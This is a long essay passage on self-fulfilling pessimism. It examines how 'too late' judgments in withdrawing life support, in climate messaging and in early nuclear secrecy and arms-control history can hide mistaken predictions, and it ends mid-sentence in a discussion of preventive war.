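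A person whose warning is heeded may get little credit for it. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent years repairing them, and there were few serious failures. Some people concluded that the repairs had worked, and others that the danger had been exaggerated. Both groups would have expected few failures, so the outcome alone couldn't show who was right. But some countries that had done much less repair work also had few failures, which gives some support to the view that the danger was exaggerated.

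The historical record can mislead when people's response to a prediction changes the outcome. Suppose that 100 windows for preventing a disaster are all open. For 50 of them, someone warns that disaster will come unless people act, and people act and prevent it. For the other 50, someone announces that it is too late, everyone gives up, and the disaster happens. A historian who checks only whether the disasters happened will conclude that every warning was wrong and every announcement was right, even though the warnings led people to prevent 50 disasters and the announcements led them to give up on 50 they could have prevented.

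This also inflates the apparent base rate. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 windows were closed, and people felt it was too late for 18 of the closed windows and 32 of the open ones. Suppose that they give up whenever they have this feeling, and that effort always succeeds at an open window. All 50 windows they abandon will end in disaster, so the feeling will seem to have been right all 50 times, when it was right only 18 times. They will also fail at the 2 closed windows where they kept working, which brings the total to 52 disasters. Anyone who counts every disaster as a closed window will put the base rate at 52% instead of 20%. If the next generation starts from 52%, the same feeling will make them 71% sure that a window has closed, when the correct figure is 36%.

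### Why people who stop don't find out

People who give up lose the chance to discover that they were wrong. The organisational learning researchers Jerker Denrell and James March analysed this in 2001 and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one.

Suppose 100 teams try a method that works half the time, and each team abandons it for good if its first two attempts fail. About 25 teams will give up, believing that the method never works. Another 25 will succeed twice and start out too hopeful, but they will keep using the method and learn its true rate. Eventually the 75 teams that kept going will put the success rate at about 50% and the other 25 will put it at zero, so the average belief is 37.5%. The average is too low, even though no team misread its own results,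 because the teams that gave up stopped collecting the evidence that would have corrected them.

Denrell and March found that this kind of learning is biased against new and risky options in particular, because these are the most likely to go badly at first. Most attempts to reduce an unfamiliar danger are both new and risky. The teams that gave up could still learn from the 75 that continued, if they hear about the results and believe them. If the whole field stops at once, no team will be producing results for the others to learn from.

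### Withdrawing life support

Doctors have measured this problem carefully. After a severe head injury or a cardiac arrest, which cuts off oxygen to the brain, many patients lie in a coma on a ventilator. If the doctors expect a very poor recovery, they and the family may decide to withdraw life support. That can be humane, and it is often what the patient would have wanted. But the patient then dies whether or not the prediction was accurate.

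In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) consider cases where doctors predict a poor outcome and stop treatment. They call the prediction "transformative" if the patient would otherwise have recovered and "operative" if the patient would have done badly anyway. Doctors can't tell which it was, because the patient dies either way. If they wrongly predict a good recovery, they continue treatment and see their mistake, so they are regularly corrected for being too optimistic but almost never for being too pessimistic.

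Decisions to withhold or withdraw treatment after acute brain injury are common and often early, and they vary widely. Graham (2020), in *Burying our mistakes*, reports that as many as 70% of deaths after such injuries follow one of these decisions, and that up to half of the decisions are made within 72 hours of admission. At six Canadian trauma centres, the rate of withdrawal within three days ranged from 30.4% to 92.9%. When researchers described one hypothetical patient to 455 specialists, about a third expected an unfavourable outcome, a third did not, and the rest were neutral.

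The patient's condition explains only part of this. Abboud, Jutras and colleagues (2026) reviewed 81 studies in *Factors influencing withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments* and found that older patients were more likely to have life support withdrawn even when their injuries were no worse. Family wishes, religion, the individual doctor and the hospital also mattered. This variation is troubling for patients, but it lets researchers compare some people who had similar injuries and received different treatment.

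Researchers get the wrong recovery rate if they don't account for patients whose treatment was withdrawn. In *Accounting for Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, Healy, Edlow and Bodien simulated head-injury patients, 27.5% of whom would have had a good outcome with continued treatment. If some of the patients whose treatment was withdrawn would have recovered, counting them all as failures gave a rate between 20.7% and 25.4%. Leaving them out could give a rate as high as 34.1%. Giving extra weight to similar patients whose treatment continued brought the estimate close to the true rate, but only when the recorded data explained why doctors had withdrawn treatment. Comparisons of real patients also assume that the recorded data explain those decisions.

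### Recovery after severe head injury

Sanders (2024), in *Recovery Potential in Patients Who Died After Withdrawal of Life-Sustaining Treatment*, used records from the TRACK-TBI research programme. According to Harvard's *Rethinking life-support decisions*, the records covered 1,392 intensive-care patients at 18 US trauma centres. Ninety had died after life-sustaining treatment was withdrawn, half of them within 5.4 days of the injury. Sanders used each patient's characteristics to estimate how likely withdrawal had been, then matched 80 of the 90 to patients who had a similar likelihood of withdrawal but whose treatment had continued.

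Researchers followed 56 of the matched patients for six months, and 31 of them (55%) died despite treatment. Of the 25 survivors, more than 30% regained at least partial independence, or more than 40% according to Harvard's article. That is roughly 8 to 10 people, about one in six of those followed. Among the patients most likely to have had treatment withdrawn, nobody was even partly independent by six months, but two reached a fairly high level of independence by twelve months.

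This is reasonable evidence that some of the 90 would have recovered, but the sample is too small to estimate how many. Sanders also found no comparable patients for ten patients. Doctors may have noticed bad signs that were missing from the database, in which case the matched patients were healthier than their records suggested.

A later study suggests that six months is too soon to judge. UPMC's *Timing of Recovery After Severe Traumatic Brain Injury* (2026) describes the study, which was led by Shawn Eagle at the University of Pittsburgh and followed patients for two years. NR Times' *Early care withdrawal may limit recovery after severe TBI, study suggests* (2026) reports that it included data from more than 500 people. Of the patients who were fully dependent on others three months after the injury, more than a third were at least partly independent by two years. Eagle says that people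 who eventually recover well often don't follow commands until nearly two weeks after the injury, but care is often withdrawn in the first three days.

The "more than a third" figure applies to people who were still alive at three months, so a family deciding on the third day can't take it as their relative's chance. The study also comes from a single centre and uses patients from TRACK-TBI, so it is not fully independent of Sanders's. Eagle himself says that withdrawal is sometimes the right decision.

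### What experts thought after cardiac arrest

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) estimated what would have happened by asking specialists rather than by matching. From 2,391 patients who had been comatose after a cardiac arrest at one Pittsburgh hospital, they selected the 1,431 who died while their prospects were still uncertain. Three or four of 38 international experts reviewed each patient's records, brain scans and brain-wave recordings, then separately estimated the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

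| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | Every expert did |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 patients (63.8%) | 227 (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31.0%) | 70 (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14.2%) | 18 (1.3%) |

Elmer and colleagues' main result, 63.8%, is easy to misread as the share of patients who would have recovered. If each of the 913 patients in that 63.8% had exactly a 1% chance of recovery, about nine would have recovered. Elmer and colleagues chose 1% because medical professionals in an earlier international survey considered it a meaningful chance. The median of all the estimates was below 1%.

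Elmer and colleagues also counted a patient if any one expert was hopeful, which raises the figure. If three experts judge independently, and each has a 20% chance of putting a hopeless patient's chance of recovery at 1% or more, at least one will do so 49% of the time. Of the 1,431 patients, 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, not after withdrawal of life support for a poor neurological prognosis. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors who expected a bad outcome might have withheld some treatments.

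The experts may have been too pessimistic, because they knew that these patients had died and had trained in hospitals where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken predictions. They did give each of 30 patients who had recovered a chance above 25%, but they had seen those patients' records up to discharge. The study is good evidence that specialists disagree about who could recover, but weak evidence about how many would have.

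### Comparing countries

In South Korea and parts of Italy, doctors rarely or never withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, took 497 patients from two large international trials whose doctors had withdrawn treatment more than 72 hours after the arrest, at least partly because of a poor neurological prognosis. They matched as many as they could to similar Korean and Italian patients and compared how the two groups were doing six months after the arrest.

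European guidelines list several signs of a poor outcome, such as missing eye reflexes or no response in the brain to stimulation of a nerve in the wrist. Under these guidelines, two or more signs are grounds for expecting a poor outcome.

| Outcome after six months | Withdrawn | Korean matches | Withdrawn | Italian matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients with two or more bad signs** | 133 | 133 | 69 | 69 |
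| Good recovery | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alive with severe disability | 0 | 20 (15%) | 0 | 17 (25%) |
| **All matched patients** | 298 | 298 | 166 | 166 |
| Good recovery | 1 (0.3%) | 55 (18%) | 0 | 43 (26%) |
| Alive with severe disability | 4 (1%) | 41 (14%) | 2 (1%) | 37 (22%) |

Among patients with two or more bad signs, continued treatment produced survivors with severe disabilities and no good recoveries. The 55 good recoveries among the 298 Korean matches therefore all came from the 148 patients who did not have two bad signs on record, a rate of 37%. The corresponding rate for the Italian matches is 46%.

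After adjusting for how likely withdrawal had been, Lagebrant and colleagues estimated that 17% to 18% of all patients who had treatment withdrawn might otherwise have recovered well. Graham cites a similar earlier estimate for patients whose treatment was withdrawn within 72 hours of a cardiac arrest. In that estimate, 26% would have survived and 64% of those survivors would have recovered well, or about 17% overall.

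Both estimates rely on matching, and hospitals in different countries differ in more than their policy on withdrawal. One of Lagebrant and colleagues' results also seems to count against a large effect. When they matched all eligible patients, whether or not doctors had withdrawn treatment, about 31% to 32% recovered well in both sets of countries. But the 497 patients made up less than a fifth of the 2,768 eligible patients in the two trials. Losing about 88 good recoveries would lower the overall rate by only about 3 percentage points, and slightly better care in the trials could hide that.

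### Patients kept alive despite poor findings

The best evidence against widespread self-fulfilling pessimism comes from the Charité hospital in Berlin. Doerrfuss, Kowski and colleagues studied patients there in *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* (2021). Doctors combined several kinds of test and in most cases observed a patient for at least seven days before withdrawing treatment. They kept some patients alive despite poor findings and discharged them still unconscious. The researchers report that they followed these patients long term and found no unexpected late recovery.

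They don't say how many patients were in that report, and finding no recoveries among 10 people would mean much less than finding none among 200. These patients had also already failed to wake during their stay in intensive care, so the result can't show what would have happened to people whose doctors gave up on the third day. The result still agrees with the Korean and Italian results for patients with two or more bad signs. Doctors' pessimism seems to be accurate when they wait and several tests agree.

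In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 people at eight German hospitals who were still comatose three days after a cardiac arrest and whose doctors did not withdraw treatment in the first four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year. Of the 18 patients with one bad sign in the first week, 5 recovered well, as did 1 of the 15 with two or more. None of the 16 patients who had two or more bad signs by the end of the second week recovered well.

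Goetze and colleagues excluded 39 patients whose doctors withdrew treatment early. Those patients' test results were as bad as, or worse than, those of patients who did badly despite continued treatment. It is reasonable to infer that most of them would have died or been severely disabled anyway, but nobody can check this.

Even a good test can be wrong about an individual patient. Doerrfuss and colleagues describe a 67-year-old woman who recovered even though her brain waves were almost flat more than four days after her doctors stopped continuous sedation. *Cerebral hypoxia, missing cortical somatosensory evoked potentials and recovery of consciousness* describes a 25-year-old architect who regained consciousness without the brain response that doctors had generally thought essential for it. If their doctors had relied on one test and withdrawn treatment, both patients' deaths would have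 been counted as further evidence that the test was never wrong.

### Waiting, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to wait. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* recommends delaying any judgment for at least 72 hours, counted from rewarming if doctors cooled the patient, and warns against treating a longer coma as proof of a poor outlook. *Differentiating Late Awakeners from Non-Awakeners in Comatose Cardiac Arrest Survivors* (Kim, Oh and Lim, 2026), a study from Seoul, found that 20 of 213 patients who were comatose at 72 hours woke later. Half of them took more than 4.4 days to wake, and a quarter took more than 8.3. Of the 19 the researchers could follow for six months, 14 were doing well.

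But 176 of the 213 never woke before they died or left hospital. Doctors who extend treatment for everyone therefore treat almost nine such patients for each one who wakes, while families wait and other patients may need the beds. Better tests can only partly reduce this burden. *External validation of the 2020 ERC/ESICM prognostication strategy algorithm after cardiac arrest* found that, in two groups of patients, the European rules never wrongly predicted a poor outcome but identified only about 58% to 60% of the patients who had one. Repeating tests also helps. When Goetze and colleagues used each patient's first brain-wave recording from the first two weeks instead of the last, the false alarm rate rose from 0% to 10%.

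Graham goes further and proposes that doctors treat aggressively at first, even when the odds look poor, unless they know the patient would not want it. They would withdraw treatment, including artificial feeding, once it became clear that the patient would not reach an acceptable level of recovery. Families could put off an irreversible decision until they knew more.

But waiting can close a different window. In the first days, a patient who comes off the ventilator will usually die quickly. Later, the patient may breathe unaided, and the family may have to wait for an infection that doctors can leave untreated. Graham proposes stopping artificial feeding to keep the choice open, but families and doctors would have to accept a slower and more disturbing death. Lagebrant and colleagues estimate that if life support had not been withdrawn, about 85 to 88 of the 497 patients would have recovered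 well, and another 61 to 95 would have survived with severe disabilities. People who accept these estimates can still disagree about whether to wait.

Researchers could learn most by continuing treatment after a poor prognosis just to see whether the prognosis was right. Mertens and colleagues think this would often be morally wrong, because it could leave patients in the condition that they and their families wanted to avoid. A less drastic option is to hide a new test's results from the doctors who decide on treatment, so that a poor result can't lead them to withdraw treatment and then seem correct because the patient did badly. Only 9 of 73 studies in a review that Mertens and colleagues cite reported doing this. Even in such studies, doctors can withdraw treatment because of older tests whose results they do see, which makes it hard to tell when those tests were wrong.

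Outside medicine, continuing after most people have given up usually takes money and time but causes no suffering. A field that has abandoned a line of work can fund two or three teams to continue and report what they find, as long as a small team can succeed alone. If the work needs 40 groups, three will fail whether or not the window is open, and their failure will make the others more certain that it has closed.

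## Whether hearing that it is too late makes people stop trying

Pessimism can cause the failure people expect only if it makes them do less. Psychologists have tested this link mostly on climate change, by showing people gloomy messages and recording what they do next. These messages may say that the danger is very great, that little time is left, or that it is already too late. The first two leave people with a reason to act, perhaps a better one than before. The third takes that reason away, and researchers have tested it far less often.

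### How many people think it is too late

In early 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,704 adults in 31 countries whether they agreed that climate change is beyond our control and that it is too late to do anything about it. According to its report, *People and Climate Change* (2026), an average of 25% agreed and 48% disagreed. Agreement ranged from 17% in Great Britain and Canada to 62% in India. India and Japan were the only countries where more people agreed than disagreed.

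In the United States, 21% agreed with an Ipsos statement saying, in part, that it is too late to do anything about climate change. YouGov's *Americans are more likely to think climate change will be harmful to the world than to them personally* reports that in a December 2025 poll, only 9% of Americans thought it was already too late to avoid the worst effects. This is odd, because "too late to avoid the worst" is a weaker claim than "too late to do anything" and should attract more people. The difference probably comes from the questions. Ipsos combined two ideas in one statement, so someone who thinks the climate changes naturally, whatever people do, could agree without despairing. YouGov offered several views to choose from, and 40% chose the view that we can still avoid the worst effects if we change course drastically.

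*Attitudes toward climate change risk among older people* groups people in England aged 50 and over by their answers to several questions and describes 11.1% as "risk-aware but fatalistic". So perhaps one person in ten in these two countries takes the danger seriously and thinks it is too late.

Many more people expect failure without thinking it is unavoidable. About six in ten Americans told Pew Research Center (2026) that the world's countries will not do enough to avoid the worst effects of climate change. In Muhlenberg College's *National Survey on Energy and the Environment Key Findings Report, Fall 2025*, only 35% of Americans believed that governments will be able to stop the most damaging effects. Among Democrats, the share who expect countries to do too little rose from 51% in 2022 to 69% in 2026. Yet 87% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that the federal government is doing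 too little. Many Democrats therefore expect governments to do too little but still want them to do more, so they should not be counted as fatalists.

### Messages about how bad things are

The largest experiment on gloomy messages ran in 63 countries between July 2022 and July 2023. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a comparison passage from *Great Expectations*. One of the 11, a text in what the researchers call a "doom and gloom" style, warned that climate change is happening faster than scientists had thought, and that people who worry about polar bears and rising seas have barely begun to grasp the terrors ahead.

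The researchers then asked people how far they believed in climate change, how strongly they supported policies to address it, and whether they would share a post about it on social media. Finally, they offered people the dull task of picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit from pages of 60 numbers. For each page that someone finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

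| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy text | Largest gain from any of the 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0 to 100) | A small rise at most | 2.3 points, from making climate change feel closer to home |
| Support for climate policy (0 to 100) | A small rise at most on average, but a fall among people with low to moderate belief | 2.6 points, from writing a letter to a child of the future |
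| Willingness to share a post | 12.1% higher | 12.1%, from the gloomy text |
| Trees planted | Fewer | None |

The gloomy text therefore made people more willing to do something easy and less willing to do something tedious. The increase in sharing doesn't show that gloom spreads, because the post they shared was a practical tip about eating less meat and dairy.

The gloomy text may have reduced tree planting by making people pessimistic or by making them impatient. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that people may have found a few trees futile against so large a problem. However, a cheerful flier that invited people to work together also reduced tree planting, as did writing a letter to a child about what they had done for the planet. All three exercises were long, and people who had already spent several minutes reading or writing may have wanted to finish. Some of the harmful effects remained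 after the researchers adjusted for the time each exercise took, so impatience may not explain everything.

Another of the 11 messages was nearly the opposite of a closure claim. It said there was still "a window of opportunity" and described successful campaigns, such as the one to protect the ozone layer. It raised support for climate policy among people with moderate to high belief, but they planted no more trees than people who read a page of Dickens instead, at least in a 15-minute online survey.

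### Doom on social media

Climate campaigners worry about "climate doom", meaning extreme portrayals of climate change, and some want to protect people against it. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom* (2026), O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden tried a method they compare to a vaccine. About half of 521 British adults watched a short video warning about emotional manipulation in headlines, with weak examples such as a writer replacing "climate crisis" with "climate apocalypse", and the rest watched a video about drawing. Everyone then scrolled through an imitation social media feed with four doom headlines, four ordinary climate headlines and four about other subjects.

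The warning worked as intended. People who had seen it rated the doom headlines 5.34 for manipulativeness on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.40 in the other group. Both groups rated the ordinary headlines about 3.3. Those who had seen the warning also disliked and flagged the doom headlines more often and shared them less.

O'Boyle and colleagues also found that people who rated the doom headlines as more manipulative had weaker intentions to cut their own emissions. For each extra point of perceived manipulation, intentions were 0.13 points lower on a 5-point scale. The researchers conclude that doom messages may undermine action and that communicators should reconsider using them.

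The correlation gives little support to that conclusion. Everyone in the study saw the doom headlines, so there was no comparison group. Political views could also explain the correlation. Right-leaning participants found all the climate headlines more manipulative, including the ordinary ones, and they may have planned to do less about their emissions before they saw any headline. The main analysis did not adjust for political views.

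The experiment also counts against a causal reading. The video raised the perceived manipulativeness of doom headlines by 0.94 points. If that perception weakened intentions at the rate the correlation implies, intentions should have fallen by 0.94 × 0.13, or about 0.12 points. Instead, they were 0.04 points higher among people who saw the video, a difference that could be chance. With about 260 people in each group, chance would rarely hide a fall of 0.12 points. So either seeing a headline as manipulative doesn't discourage people, or the video encouraged them in some other way that offset the discouragement.

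### Fear, dread and lost causes

People who feel more fear or distress often take more action. For *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 418 people in Britain. They found that support for climate policies was higher among people who felt more fearful and lower among those who felt more dread. Neither feeling predicted how many trees people planted. The researchers suggest that dread may be fear so strong that people defend themselves against it. They also cite studies in which people who were more distressed about the climate were more active in campaigns.

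These links are weak evidence about causes. Campaigning may cause distress, rather than the reverse, by filling people's days with bad news. Gradidge and colleagues also asked how people felt in general, not how they felt about the climate. They tested ten emotions against three outcomes, and with 30 tests at the usual threshold, one or two links should appear by chance. The result therefore needs repeating before campaigners try to cause fear without dread.

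Some people keep going even though they think they have lost. Zaremba, Kulesza and colleagues (2022), in *A wise person plants a tree a day before the end of the world*, interviewed 40 people in Poland who were very worried about the climate. Several considered it a lost cause. They described hopelessness that paralysed them for hours or days, and milder resignation that came back for weeks at a time. But some stayed in the climate movement. A 23-year-old woman said she would lose all self-respect if she did nothing, and a 51-year-old man said he was no less willing to act even though he believed the planet would probably not be saved.

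People like these don't fit the model in which people join a group effort only if they think it is likely enough to succeed. They act partly because of what quitting would imply about them, and a lower chance of success doesn't change that. It is hard to know how common they are, because Zaremba and colleagues chose from volunteers who described themselves as strongly concerned, and 23 of the 40 were activists or worked in the field. Someone who had despaired and lost interest probably would not have answered the advertisement.

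### The claim that the window has closed

One small experiment did tell some participants that it was too late to act. For *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* (2022), MacKinnon, Davis and Arnocky gave 140 North American adults one of two invented magazine articles. The pessimistic article stated that "our window for action has closed" and that nothing could stop the damage. The optimistic one gave reasons for hope, such as endangered species that conservationists are saving. The researchers then asked participants how optimistic they felt and whether they intended to buy green products, and invited them to donate their $1 payment to the World Wildlife Fund and to leave an email address for a fictitious environmental group.

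People who read the hopeful article scored 0.42 points higher on a 5-point scale of optimism. People who were one point more optimistic scored 0.27 points higher on intentions to buy green products. Multiplying the two gives the article's effect through optimism, about 0.11 points (0.42 × 0.27). The same method gives about two more donors and three more email addresses per hundred people.

If the effects are real, they are small, though losing a few participants can make an effort fail if it barely has enough. The study's design also leaves doubt about whether they are real. MacKinnon and colleagues randomly assigned the articles, but they could not randomly assign optimism, so the second half of each multiplication is only a correlation. People with more money or better health might be both more cheerful and more generous. The researchers did not report a simple comparison of how many people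 donated after each article, and only 17 people donated. They also had no group that read something neutral, so the hopeful article may have encouraged people while the pessimistic one had no effect. In that case, the study would provide no evidence that telling people it is too late reduces effort.

Researchers who expect people to be discouraged by hearing that it is too late often cite learned helplessness. In the 1960s the psychologists Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave electric shocks to dogs. Some of the dogs could end the shocks by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. When the dogs were later shocked in a box that they could escape by jumping over a barrier, most of the second group failed to escape. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference.

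In 2016, after decades of research on the brain, the same two psychologists reversed their theory. In *Learned Helplessness at Fifty*, they argued that passivity is the automatic, unlearned response to prolonged harm, and that animals overcome it when they learn that they have some control.

The revised theory suggests a different remedy. Under the original theory, the remedy is to stop teaching people that their efforts are useless, for instance by toning down the news. Under the newer one, people need to experience efforts that work, such as a local campaign that wins something, and cheerful news alone may do little. But both theories concern animals that suffered repeated shocks, and reading a magazine article is much milder. MacKinnon and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who felt helpless were less likely to donate or to join an environmental group, but that doesn't show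 that a message had made them feel helpless.

### Twelve years to save the planet

In October 2018 the IPCC reported that the world would have to cut net carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below 2010 levels by 2030 to keep warming to 1.5 °C. Campaigners and journalists turned this into "12 years to save the planet", which made the timetable for one ambitious goal sound like the last date for doing anything.

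The case for such deadlines is that people put off whatever they can, and a date makes a distant danger urgent and gives voters something to hold a government to. In a blog post defending deadlines, *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, Dierickx (2019) adds that climate politics already centers on a temperature target, so it makes little sense to object to the date that follows from it.

The evidence that deadlines mobilize people is weak. *When a bleak future comes closer* (2024), an experiment on climate messages, found that frightening messages with a short time frame made people see the problem more clearly and feel more involved than hopeful messages did. This gives some support for telling people that time is short, but the finding concerns their thoughts and feelings rather than their actions. School strikes for the climate spread around the world in 2019, when the deadline slogan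 was widespread, but Greta Thunberg had begun hers in August 2018, two months before the IPCC's report.

*Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) called on the IPCC to openly challenge the deadline's credibility. The danger is greatest once the date has passed. People who believed in the deadline may then become fatalistic and conclude that it is too late, while those who see the world carrying on may decide that the warning was false and trust the next one less.

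Some climate deadlines have already passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) cites a June 2017 *Nature* article, "Three years to safeguard our climate", by seven prominent figures in climate policy. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions were still rising or even level after 2020. Emissions fell in 2020 because of the pandemic, then rose to new records. By then most campaigners were counting down to 2030 instead. Replacing each expired deadline with a later one keeps a movement's members from becoming fatalistic, but it gives doubters a reason to disbelieve the new deadline.

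### What happened as warming reached 1.5 °C

In 2024, the planet was more than 1.5 °C warmer than before industrialisation for the first time in a calendar year. The Paris goal refers to an average over decades, which was still below 1.5 °C, but many people had treated that figure as the line between safety and disaster. If reaching it made people fatalistic, we would expect more of them to think now that it is too late, and fewer to want governments to act.

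American polls show little sign that hearing it is too late makes people stop trying. The share who think it is too late to avoid the worst effects of climate change was 11% in an earlier YouGov poll, *Climate Change poll results*, and 9% in December 2025, a difference well within the margin of error. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who want the federal government to do more about climate change is slightly higher than it was during Joe Biden's presidency. However, Biden's successor has done much less about the climate, which could explain the increase.

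Less reassuringly, Ipsos found that in all 26 countries it surveyed in both 2021 and 2026, fewer people now agree that individuals who don't act will be failing future generations. Ipsos attributes this partly to a growing sense of powerlessness. It also reports that people increasingly look to governments and companies to lead, and that worries about prices and war have drawn attention away from the climate. Any of these could explain the fall, and people who want governments to act instead of individuals have not given up.

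Disbelief may be growing among Republicans. Between May and December 2025, the share who told YouGov that climate change is likely to do serious damage to the world economy fell from 48% to 29%. Nothing in the polls connects this drop to a missed deadline, and party politics is at least as likely a cause.

A better test would ask the same people the same question before and after a deadline they had believed in. This could be done around the end of 2030, since many people will remember the slogan. Their answers may depend on what they think the date was for. One of the Polish interviewees, a man of 21, was putting off his tears until "it is too late to act", which suggests that he might stop trying when the decade ends. A woman of 42 already doubted that governments would fully meet their targets, but expected partial success to spare the world some warming. She said that "every fraction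 of the degree on this thermometer counts", so the passing of a deadline would not give her a reason to stop.

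## Nuclear weapons and the last chance to act

Since the 1930s, scientists, generals and heads of government have repeatedly judged that the last chance to stop someone getting the bomb was passing or had passed. Historians can now read much of the evidence behind these judgments and compare the judgments with what happened, whereas most climate deadlines cannot yet be tested this way.

### Keeping fission secret

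The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about a nuclear bomb before anyone knew how to make one. In 1933 he realised that if a particle striking an atomic nucleus released two more, each could strike another nucleus and the reaction would multiply. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), which draws on private papers and interviews, describes how Szilard proposed in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Szilard expected most people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late".

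Scientists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium. A chain reaction would be possible if the splitting nucleus released enough new neutrons. Szilard, by then at Columbia University, asked his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that one would happen and taking precautions.

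By mid-March 1939, physicists at Columbia and Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had both detected the neutrons. Szilard's friends then proposed that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but ask the editors not to print them. Leading British physicists, a group in Washington and Niels Bohr agreed, though Bohr doubted that secrecy could work. The plan now lacked only the agreement of the French.

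Joliot's team cabled around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", because the American press had already reported the Washington group's work in February. This was a misunderstanding. The Washington group had seen only the neutrons that emerge seconds after fission, which are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained this the next day, and Joliot replied that he would publish anyway. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission, though the true figure is about 2.5. Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, then alerted their governments, which began to support research.

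*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official American history of the bomb project, attributes Joliot's refusal to the publication of a single letter. But Joliot still refused after Szilard removed that reason. Weart found several other reasons. The French believed in open science, needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that their rivals would keep an unprecedented pact. They also expected any privately circulated papers to reach Germany. Their argument that it was too late was the most polite of their reasons and perhaps the least important.

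A year later the physicists tried again. A US government committee had declined to impose censorship and suggested that they censor themselves. Szilard withheld his calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi, under protest, withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which meant it could be used to slow them down in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later called plutonium.

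On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* published a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step towards plutonium without seeing its importance. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun writing to journal editors, and he persuaded them to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission.

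German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. A stronger claim is hard to support, because Germany spent far less than the United States on a bomb and would still have needed years of work after building a reactor. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals no longer mentioned fission and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

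The French were right that one fact was already public, since they had announced in March that fission releases neutrons. But a bomb depended on several discoveries, most of which physicists had not yet made in April 1939, and they could still keep later findings about carbon and plutonium secret.

### International control after the war

In June 1945 a committee of project scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, warned the US government that secrecy would not protect the American lead for long. The Franck Report estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome it. The committee wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on uninhabited ground first, because a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust that international control required. A scientific panel that included Fermi replied that it could think of no demonstration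 likely to end the war.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, had thought it might take as long as twenty years. The committee's technical forecast was excellent, but its political argument is harder to judge. Stalin knew of the American project from spies before Hiroshima and may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans did with theirs. If so, there was no window for agreement for the attack on Japan to close.

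The United States made its offer in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. Baruch told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". The plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while only the United States had bombs. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled afterwards, which would have left the United States disarmed with no way of checking on anyone else. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it went no further.

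Someone who said in 1947 that it was too late to prevent an arms race would have been right. The United States and the Soviet Union together had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s. But Baruch's two alternatives did not include what governments did next. They set up an agency to inspect civil nuclear plants in 1957, banned most nuclear tests in 1963, and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968. The treaty lets five countries keep their weapons while promising to negotiate disarmament, and the others renounce weapons in return for help with civil nuclear power. It is much weaker than Baruch's plan, but it has lasted more than half a century, and nearly every country belongs to it.

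### Striking before the advantage was lost

Some people concluded from the failure of international control that the United States should fight the Soviet Union while it still had the advantage. Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), calls this a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be relatively weaker later. A state launches a preemptive attack, by contrast, to strike first when it thinks the enemy is about to attack.

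The case for preventive war compares a war now with a possible war later. Let W be the cost of fighting now, L the cost of fighting later, p the chance of a later war if the state does nothing, and r the chance of a later war if it attacks now. Attacking now is better only if

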